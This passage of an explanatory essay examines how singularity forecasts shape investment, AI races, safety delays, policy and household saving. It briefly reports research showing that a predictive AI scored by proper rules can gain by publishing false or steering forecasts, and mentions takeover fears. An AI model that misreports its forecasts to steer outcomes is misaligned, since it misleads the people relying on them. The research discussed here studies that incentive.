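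Slower growth in funding has a much larger effect. If caution cut the yearly growth of research effort from 3-fold to 1.7-fold, ten years would bring only about five years' worth of progress in algorithms. If the chance of a transition depends on that progress, the chance would fall from 65% to 41%. Both calculations leave out the extra research that better AI can do. A burst of enthusiasm therefore matters much less than a belief that keeps investors increasing their funding every year.

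Much of the investment in AI may come from companies that expect only ordinary profits from it. If the prospect of those profits is enough to keep them investing, belief in an early singularity does little to make one more likely.

### When forecasters can influence the outcome

Machine learning researchers have revived the subject under the name *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (*Performative Prediction*, 2020) use the term for predictions that change what they are meant to predict. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make the borrower more likely to default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which someone fits a model to data and then changes the data by using the model.

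Companies usually deal with this by retraining their models on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, repeated retraining converges on a *performatively stable* model if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, and is equivalent to Grunberg and Modigliani's fixed point. Companies find this model by trial and error over thousands of loans, which nobody can do for a singularity.

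A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means predicting the world as it is, from steering, which means pushing the world towards something easier to predict. In the example with the 30% threshold, suppose forecasts are scored by their squared error, with the outcome counted as 1 if the transition arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.24 for one of 40%. Both forecasts are honest, but a forecaster who wants a good score should publish 10% and keep investors cautious, because an event with a 10% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance.

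The incentive can also reward false forecasts. In the version with evenly spread thresholds, the honest forecast of 14% has an average penalty of about 0.12. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 10% and has an average penalty of only 0.10. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it is one of the extremes. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in the paper's simulations.

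Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because each would be correct if readers believed it. But a forecast slightly below 60% makes the true chance lower still, and one slightly above makes it higher still, so repeated corrections would lead away from 60% and towards 10% or 90%. They also found that prediction markets lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. This is a reason to be more careful with one famous person's forecast than with a price set by many traders.

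Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Suppose a forecast of 30% or more led governments to restrict AI, which cut the true chance of the transition to 10%, while any lower forecast left it at 40%. Every forecast would then be wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can get around this by choosing between forecasts at random. If they publish 29.9% two times out of three and 30% the rest of the time, the transition arrives in 30% of cases on average, and the forecasts look well calibrated.

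Perdomo answers the critics of Grunberg and Modigliani with a method that works however abruptly people react. But he also shows that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the differences between outcomes. In the example, the published number hardly changes while the true chance jumps between 10% and 40%. The calibration also appears only over many repetitions, so it is of little help to someone who wants to know about a single event.

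### Caballero's model of an AI boom

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Ricardo Caballero (2026) also applies the idea of self-fulfilling optimism to the present boom, using a model of saving and interest rates. He argues that share prices can be too high to last and still leave the economy permanently richer. The July version of the paper keeps the three parts of the January version but changes the argument considerably.

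- **Share prices drive investment.** *Tobin's q* is the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a data centre costs $1 billion to build and investors value it at $1.3 billion, building another one is profitable. In the model, capital grows each year by ψ × log *q* − δ, where δ is the rate at which it wears out and ψ measures how strongly companies respond to prices. If δ is 10% and ψ is 1, capital grows by 16% a year when *q* is 1.3 and stays constant when *q* is about 1.11.
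- **AI capital does the work of people.** Normally each extra machine earns less than the last, because there are fewer workers to use it. AI adds labour along with capital, so over a certain range the return stops falling. It falls again once companies have used up the available data, power and capacity to reorganise.
- **The owners save more as they get richer.** AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who in this model value wealth for its own sake. The return they require is ρ/(1 + θ*W*), where *W* is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their wish to be wealthy. If ρ is 6%, they require 4% when θ*W* is 0.5, but only 2% when they are four times as rich.

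These assumptions can produce two *steady states*, levels of capital at which the economy can stay indefinitely. In the low one, companies hardly use AI, and owners are too poor to accept the return that more capital would bring. In the high one, companies use as much AI as they can, and the owners are rich enough to accept a lower return. A threshold separates the two. Below it, capital earns less than its owners require, so the economy slides back to the low state. Above it, capital earns more than they require, so they keep adding to it until the economy reaches the high state. If θ were zero, the required return would never fall and there would normally be only one steady state.

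In the July version, the economy moves from the low state to the high one only if investors overestimate the return on AI capital for a while. Their mistake raises share prices, which increases investment and moves capital towards the threshold. But investors learn from disappointing returns. If they start by expecting an extra return of *x* a year, after *t* years they expect *x*/(1 + *ht*), where *h* is the speed at which they learn.

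The boom succeeds only if capital passes the threshold before optimism becomes too weak to sustain investment. Suppose investors need to expect an extra 3 percentage points until companies start to use AI widely, and that this requirement then falls steadily as capital grows, reaching zero at the threshold. If investors start by expecting an extra 6 points and *h* is 0.2, their optimism falls to 3 points after five years and 1.5 points after 15. For the boom to succeed, companies must be using AI widely within five years, and capital must cover half of the remaining distance to the threshold by year 15. If investors learn twice as fast, both periods are halved.

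If capital passes the threshold in time, share prices can return to normal and the economy still moves to the high state. Otherwise, prices crash and the economy goes back to where it started. Either way, the owners pay for the boom by consuming less and earning lower returns than they expected. Wages never fall below their starting level and end up higher if the boom succeeds, although workers' share of income is smaller. The wage result depends on companies adding ordinary capital as they add AI, so it is little reassurance to someone whose job AI takes over.

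In the January version, Caballero described the boom as "rational but fragile", and it did not depend on anyone making a mistake. If all investors became optimistic together, share prices would rise, and the resulting growth could justify those prices. If they lost confidence together, prices would crash, investment would stop, and the slump would justify their pessimism. Both beliefs could be self-fulfilling, like the forecasts of 10% and 40% in the example above.

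In the July revision, the optimism works more like the forecast of 95%. It changes what happens, but investors never receive the extra return they expected. This makes the boom look less like a self-fulfilling prophecy and more like a costly mistake with a useful side effect. It also weakens the case for treating high share prices as evidence that investors have understood something. The two versions, six months apart, differ on whether rational investors could produce the boom, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

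Neither version models a singularity. The high-capital state is a richer economy in which growth has stopped again. Technology does not improve, AI plays no part in research, and the amount of AI that companies can use has a fixed limit. At best, the model explains how optimism could lead investors to fund a great many data centres. Whether those data centres would then set off runaway improvement in AI depends on how strongly AI feeds back into research, which investors' beliefs cannot change.

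The model is also hard to test. Caballero says its numerical examples are only illustrations. The model predicts high interest rates during the boom and lower ones afterwards, so it can fit both the high real yields of late 2026 and the falls in long-term yields around AI releases. AI capital also wears out quickly. If it depreciates at 25% a year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, half of it is gone in less than two and a half years unless companies replace it, so a boom that ended just short of the threshold would leave little capital behind.

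### Bubbles that investors see coming

Investors may pay more for technology shares than the future dividends are worth, and not be making a mistake. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2025, revised August 2026) models a bubble in which investors are all rational, all agree, and all know that prices will eventually collapse.

In the simplest version, people earn money when young and buy shares to save for old age. They always save the same fraction of their income, say half. If the young earn 100 and the shares pay 5 in dividends, the shares are worth 50, or ten times the dividends. If a new technology doubles incomes but raises dividends only to 6, the shares are worth 100, or nearly 17 times the dividends. As long as incomes keep outgrowing dividends, this ratio keeps rising, and buyers rely more and more on selling to the next generation. The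 bubble collapses when the technology matures and incomes and dividends start to grow at the same rate. Nobody knows when that will be. If people knew the date, nobody would pay a bubble price just before it, so nobody would pay one earlier either, and the bubble could never start.

In the fuller version of the model, skilled people choose between making products and doing research, which means founding companies based on new ideas. Because founders can sell shares at bubble prices, more people choose research, and the knowledge they create remains useful after the crash. A longer boom ends in a deeper fall but leaves the economy with higher output afterwards. While the boom lasts, moving skilled people into research lowers current output and the wages of the unskilled. Hirano and colleagues calculate these effects for a single period with everything else held fixed, so the results are not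 a forecast of what a whole boom would do.

Optimism plays no part in this bubble. The model has only one possible outcome, so a change of mood cannot start or end the boom. If AI shares work this way, the money would reach AI research even if investors never talked of a singularity. But the result requires people to be unusually tolerant of risk, with a risk aversion below 1. Andrews and Farboodi, for instance, used 2 in their study of bond yields.

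### Moore's law, the dot-com boom and AI winters

Moore's law is the best historical example of a technology forecast that helped to bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s until 2016 the chip industry published detailed roadmaps that listed what each generation of chips would need and when.

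Such a forecast is useful because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. A company that develops a more precise machine for printing circuits loses money if the right chemicals and design software aren't ready at the same time. The roadmap gave suppliers a common date, and each had a reason to meet that date because it expected the others to. In Palacio-Vera's terms they were "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like wheat farmers who plant less because they expect others to plant more. Palacio-Vera finds that a group of trackers can make a forecast come true just by believing it.

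Still, the roadmap is only part of the explanation. Chips had already improved rapidly for more than 25 years before the industry wrote its first roadmap. Physical limits also stopped some kinds of progress, even though the same companies had similar plans and plenty of money to pursue them. Around 2000, Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but heat limited them to around 4. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, note that clock speed and single-core performance levelled off while the number of transistors kept rising.

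The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is closer to Caballero's July model. Telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable relying on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. Traffic was actually growing at closer to double each year. The cable didn't make the claim come true, and the Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. But the cable remained, and cheap capacity later helped video and cloud computing to spread. Most of the money made from the internet that the original investors had paid for went to other people.

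It is hard to tell how much the boom hastened any of this, because nobody can observe how the internet would have developed without it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because unused chips, unlike unused fibre, don't stay useful for decades.

In AI itself, optimism has several times attracted money for work that then fell short of predictions. After the bold predictions of the 1950s and 1960s, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut funding in 1973, and American military funding also shrank. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on *expert systems*, programs that followed rules written down by specialists, but the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Researchers call the periods of reduced funding that followed *AI winters*.

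In terms of the earlier example, investors had believed a forecast of 95% when even heavy funding could not have raised the chance above a few per cent, because computers were too slow. The neural network that started the current era of AI in 2012 trained for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, would have taken roughly 90 years to do the same calculation. Confidence in neural networks could not have made up for that difference, although some of the ideas might have come sooner if people had been confident earlier.

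The winters also suggest that too much optimism can do harm. Disappointed funders became suspicious of the whole field rather than settling on a realistic forecast, and for years some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in their funding applications. A forecast that helps to fulfil itself by attracting money can therefore make the predicted outcome less likely once it has failed.

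Roman and Bertolotti built a mathematical model of such cycles. In it, each technology grows towards a ceiling, which rises only when related technologies improve. Investment follows supply and demand. If investment is too strong, the market swings between boom and bust, and linking many technologies together can make the swings chaotic. The model reproduces the ups and downs in sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, but Roman and Bertolotti did not estimate how close AI is to the point where chaos begins. Their model makes a new AI winter conceivable but does not provide a probability for one.

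If AI investment collapsed today, the industry would be in a stronger position than it was before the collapses of the 1970s and 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $100 billion a year from customers, whereas most earlier AI research depended on a few government agencies. But that revenue is still far below what the industry spends on data centres, so a loss of confidence could sharply slow the growth in computing power. The algorithms discovered during the boom would outlast the chips and remain available to anyone who funded the next boom.

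## Forecasts that make companies and governments hurry or slow down

A forecast that the singularity is near attracts investors, but it can also frighten people. A government that expects superintelligence by 2028 might spend heavily to get it before a rival does, or it might try to stop anyone from building it. Some companies and governments have begun to do both, although the spending would speed up development and the attempts to stop it would slow it down.

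### Why an early date can start a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

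A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1.5.

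| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The model contains no dates, but a forecast can change the level of enmity. A company that comes second with an ordinary technology loses some sales, but if the first superintelligence will give its owner lasting power over everyone else, coming second is a catastrophe and enmity is close to 1. A forecast of an early date may also attract more teams.

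Knowing about abilities makes a disaster more likely in every row, which counts against AI companies being open about their progress. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build.

### The race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* applied similar reasoning to countries. He expected AI to be a decisive strategic technology and warned that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy to beat China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wanted the United States to wait until China could see that it would lose, then offer it non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and against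 the spread of superintelligence.

Fear that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance was already influential in Washington, and it partly motivated the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

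The talk of a race continued under President Trump, even though several of his officials doubted that AGI was near. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that America must give up AI rules to beat China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, as Lawfare reports. (*Alignment* is how reliably an AI does what its developers intend.)

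Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In an article for The Wire China that year, he and Kristy Loke wrote that Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that most of their influential advisers did not think it was imminent. They said the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The government also has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would need. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence.

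Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. To see when that would happen, suppose two countries each choose whether to race, and one of them values the outcomes as follows.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 3 |

This country does best by racing if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to race, and by holding back otherwise. If the other country values the outcomes the same way, either a race or mutual restraint can last, and a persuasive essay could move both countries from restraint to a race. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each country would race whatever it believed or was told about the other.

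The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a country gains by getting there first. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that gain being large. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that it is smaller, since going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* questions the value of beating China by a year or two if the winner then stands by while China catches up. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is one answer to this, but it requires China to give up just when it has most to fear. The gain is smaller still if the winner might lose control of what it has built. Rendall and colleagues add this danger to the older ones of losing the race and provoking a war.

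People who favour racing reply that rivals would compete anyway, which is largely true of companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) presents the view that America lets its companies race largely because of its rivalry with China, so the two countries would have to agree first.

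The reply is only half right about China. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and they would probably try even without American talk of a race. But they have had far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. China would have AI companies in any case, but whether its government pays for a crash programme could depend on what it thinks the US government is doing. The AI Now Institute objects to the "veneer of inevitability" that talk of AGI gives to such arguments.

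### Anthropic's six-week delay

The same expectation of very fast progress has led Anthropic to slow down slightly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies must slow down enough to steer safely. He still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

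StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main announcement of Amodei's essay. Anthropic has delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

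The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay to one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that researchers can keep improving algorithms while the run is on hold. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the estimate.

Another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would slow every round of the feedback between better AI and faster research. The table gives the estimated delays if companies kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period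 would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These waits achieve little because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. These estimates all depend on one model with very uncertain inputs, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

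One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages. Outsiders can't easily check this. Another commenter points to bigger sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

Amodei also responds to the race model, in which precautions only slow a team down. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that when they told the companies they had turned down why, those companies became more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

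A commenter's rough numbers help to weigh the two effects. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, the overall chance is 70% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and lowers both figures by 15 points, the overall chance with Anthropic in the race falls to 55%, and it should drop out. Anthropic's case for staying in therefore rests on a guess about how much it speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured.

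The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay, and in July it proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now and try very hard to negotiate one. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would restart research and go as slowly as possible without losing.

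### Responses to events that have not happened

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

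Companies have a good reason to act on a forecast: if AI research can accelerate sharply within months, a company that waits for proof may have no time left to prepare. But an outside evaluator such as METR can check a measured speed-up far more easily than an expected one. A company that can rely on forecasts to decide whether it has met a threshold could also forecast slower progress to justify saying it has not.

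Politicians are also responding to events they expect. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, the bill depends heavily on its list of precursors. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

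The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Unlike a ban in one country, such an agreement could reassure each government that the others are also holding back. In the example above, that would mean lowering each country's estimate of the chance that the other is racing to below 40%.

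A government can hurry and slow down at the same time. In September, President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Warnings that succeed

If a warning persuades people to slow down, the transition may not arrive on the predicted date, and the forecaster will look foolish. Self-defeating forecasts like this make the record of forecasts harder to judge.

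Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a transition by the end of 2028 at 50% if nobody acts, a sceptic puts it at 5%, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If nobody acts and no transition comes, the observer's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 34%. If governments act and cut those chances to 10% and 1%, the lack of a transition should lower that trust only to 48%. Many people will probably judge the forecaster as though nobody had acted.

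A forecaster whose model was wrong can misuse this argument by claiming that the warning worked. That claim is plausible only if the slowdown was large enough to explain the error. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial slowdown when they gave 2027 as the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but their group estimates that Anthropic's measures would change that date by a few weeks at most. If nobody does much more to slow development and no such AI exists by the end of 2028, the forecasters can't attribute their error to a slowdown. Publishing these estimates in advance makes the excuse much harder to use later.

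### Who gains from an early date

People who announce early dates often have something to gain. Aschenbrenner launched his fund shortly after publishing his essay. Amodei's call to slow down appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. People who warn that a product may soon be dangerously powerful are also telling investors that it is powerful. Grba (2026), an artist and scholar who criticises such predictions, writes that speculation about superintelligence and the singularity fuels the rhetoric of companies and pundits.

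Some evidence suggests that company heads' forecasts are biased. The failed predictions by Musk, Altman and Amodei in AI Forecast Ledger's list all gave dates that were too early, whereas honest errors should include some that are too late. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

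But in Todd's comparison, company heads were only a little too optimistic, while most other forecasters erred further in the other direction. Some people outside the companies are at least as alarmed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow down their own employers. These groups aren't fully independent of one another, since they read the same research and often know each other, but a wish to sell shares can't explain all of their views.

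Some companies and investors also have an interest in late dates. The chip maker Nvidia has called export controls misguided, and they are harder to justify if AGI is far away. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The firm has funded campaigns against AI regulation, which is easier to resist if no dramatic change is expected soon. If Amodei's shares are a reason to discount his forecast, these interests are a reason to discount the denials too.

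Company heads' spending is harder to fake than their statements. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic buys too little computing power for a company whose chief executive expects his "country of geniuses" within a few years. If Anthropic spends less than his forecast seems to justify, he may privately doubt it. He may also just be prudent, because a company that spent as though the date were certain might go bankrupt if the technology or its customers arrived a year late.

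## How the belief changes saving, work and personal bets

Households face a smaller version of Amodei's problem. Money saved for 2050 may be useless if a singularity comes first, but people who spend it now will be poor in 2050 if the singularity doesn't come.

### How much a consistent believer would save

Suppose a person earns all their income in the first half of life, lives on savings in the second half, and cares equally about both halves. Their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they consume, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when they consume twice as much. If they are sure their savings will keep their value, they save 50% of their income.

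Now suppose they see a chance *p* that savings will be worthless, because everyone will be dead or so rich that money no longer matters. They should save until the last dollar saved is worth as much to them as the last dollar spent. If *a* is the share of income they save, this means 1/(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*)/*a*, which gives *a* = (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). The equation is a special case of one in *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012), a study of people who expected the world to end in May 2011. The last column of the table adds a pension worth 20% of working income, which pays out as long as money still matters.

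| Chance that savings will be worthless | Share of income saved | Share saved with a pension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% | 29% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% | 0% |

A 30% chance that savings will become worthless is a radical belief, but it lowers saving only from 50% to 41% of income. The person still has a 70% chance of needing the money, and being old with no money is very bad. Even someone who puts the chance at 90% should save 9% of income if they have no pension.

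The conclusion reverses if AI destroys wages but not the value of assets. Suppose another person earns the same wage in both halves of life and can save at no interest. Without AI, they have no reason to save. If they see a 10% chance that AI will eliminate their later wages, they should save 20% of their income now, and at 30% they should save 32%. These figures assume the person would have only savings to live on if their wages disappeared. If the government then paid them 30% of their old wage, a 10% chance of losing their wages would justify saving only 8% of their income.

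Many believers think both outcomes are possible. If this second person sees a 30% chance that savings will be worthless and a 10% chance that AI will take their wages and leave assets intact, they should save 15% of their income, assuming there is no government support. That is more than they would save if AI did not exist, because the smaller risk of having neither wages nor savings matters more than the larger risk of having saved for nothing.

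Households in Maresca's model do this to an extreme, because their wealth also determines how much AI labour they will own. A worried worker can also choose which assets to save in, and Chen argues that AI stocks may work as insurance.

On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk said, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, whether or not they have savings. He also expects AI to replace workers, starting with white-collar jobs.

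Musk's advice not to save for retirement holds only if he is right about the abundance, its wide distribution and the timing. RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) quotes him setting a weaker condition, "If any of the things that we've said are true". If AI replaces workers and nobody shares the proceeds with them, one of his predictions will have come true, but savings will matter more. In the example above, someone with a modest pension would need to be at least 80% sure of all three before they stopped saving. The founder of a New Zealand investment firm told RNZ that the advice was poor and a major risk for most people.

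### Followers of Harold Camping

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world. If he was right, money would be useless after that date, so economists had a rare chance to measure how strongly people believed a prediction with a fixed date.

On 8 and 15 May, Augenblick and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible class and offered volunteers a choice between a $5 cheque immediately and a larger one payable in four weeks. Volunteers marked which later amounts, up to $500, they would take instead of the $5. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count and drew a ball from a bag to set the later amount. Because the draw set the amount, volunteers could not get a larger offer by exaggerating how much they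 wanted for waiting. For comparison, the researchers made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, whose members also expect Judgment Day but do not set a date for it.

| | Camping's followers | Adventists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
| Median amount that would persuade them to wait | $500 | $7 |
| Average amount | $487 | About $20 |

All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 at once to any later amount on offer. The exception would have waited for $200.

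The Adventists' answers make it possible to separate belief from impatience. Their median of $7 suggests that they valued a dollar in four weeks at 5/7 of a dollar now. If Camping's followers were equally impatient, any who saw more than a 1.4% chance that the world would continue should have preferred $500 in four weeks to $5 now. So the followers seem to have been at least 98.6% sure that it would end. Several also told the researchers that they were spending down their bank accounts or making similar decisions.

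The experiment was small, and the volunteers may not have been typical. About half of them withdrew after reading the consent form, and some people refused to take part because the experiment seemed too much like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. The strictest believers may therefore be missing. The stakes were also low, since the average prize was $79 and research ethics rules prevented much larger ones. Someone might give up $79 for their faith but not $500,000. The researchers tried to test this by giving some volunteers a 50% chance that their choice would count and others only 6%. The results hardly differed, but with 23 people only a large difference would have shown up.

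The experiment shows that people can believe an extreme prediction about a date sincerely enough to give up money for it. The method would work badly for a singularity expected in 2030 or 2045, because people are so impatient about small sums. If the Adventists' monthly impatience continued for a whole year, they would want about $280 next year to give up $5 now, even without believing that the world was ending.

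When 21 May passed uneventfully, members of an online forum proposed new dates within hours. One argued that Camping had meant midnight in Jerusalem, and when that passed too, another pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. AI forecasters also move their dates, but unlike Camping's followers, who had left no room for error, those who published a probability distribution for AI's arrival had already given later dates some probability.

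### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war is in some ways a better comparison, because people could think a war was likely without expecting it on a particular date. In the 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod suggested that this fear had reduced saving in the United States.

Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries in 1981–84 and found that people saved less where more of the population thought a world war was likely. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the net private saving rate was 4.1 points lower, after adjusting for other influences on saving.

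That is too large to be a direct effect of belief. Suppose a country saves 10% of its income and a tenth of its people, with average incomes and savings, become so afraid of war that they stop saving. The saving rate falls by only one percentage point. A fall of four points would require them to spend much more than they earn, or everyone else to be more afraid too. With only 19 countries, an unrelated difference between them could also explain part of the pattern.

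The 1980s give another reason for doubt. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who saw at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. Slemrod's estimate implies that this drop should have raised the saving rate by about nine percentage points. But Americans saved a smaller share of their income at the end of the decade than at the start.

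Evidence about individuals is more convincing. In telephone surveys from April and October 1990, Russett and Slemrod found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. The link held after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, which matters because gloomy people might both fear war and neglect their finances. Even so, the surveys can't establish that fear caused the lower saving.

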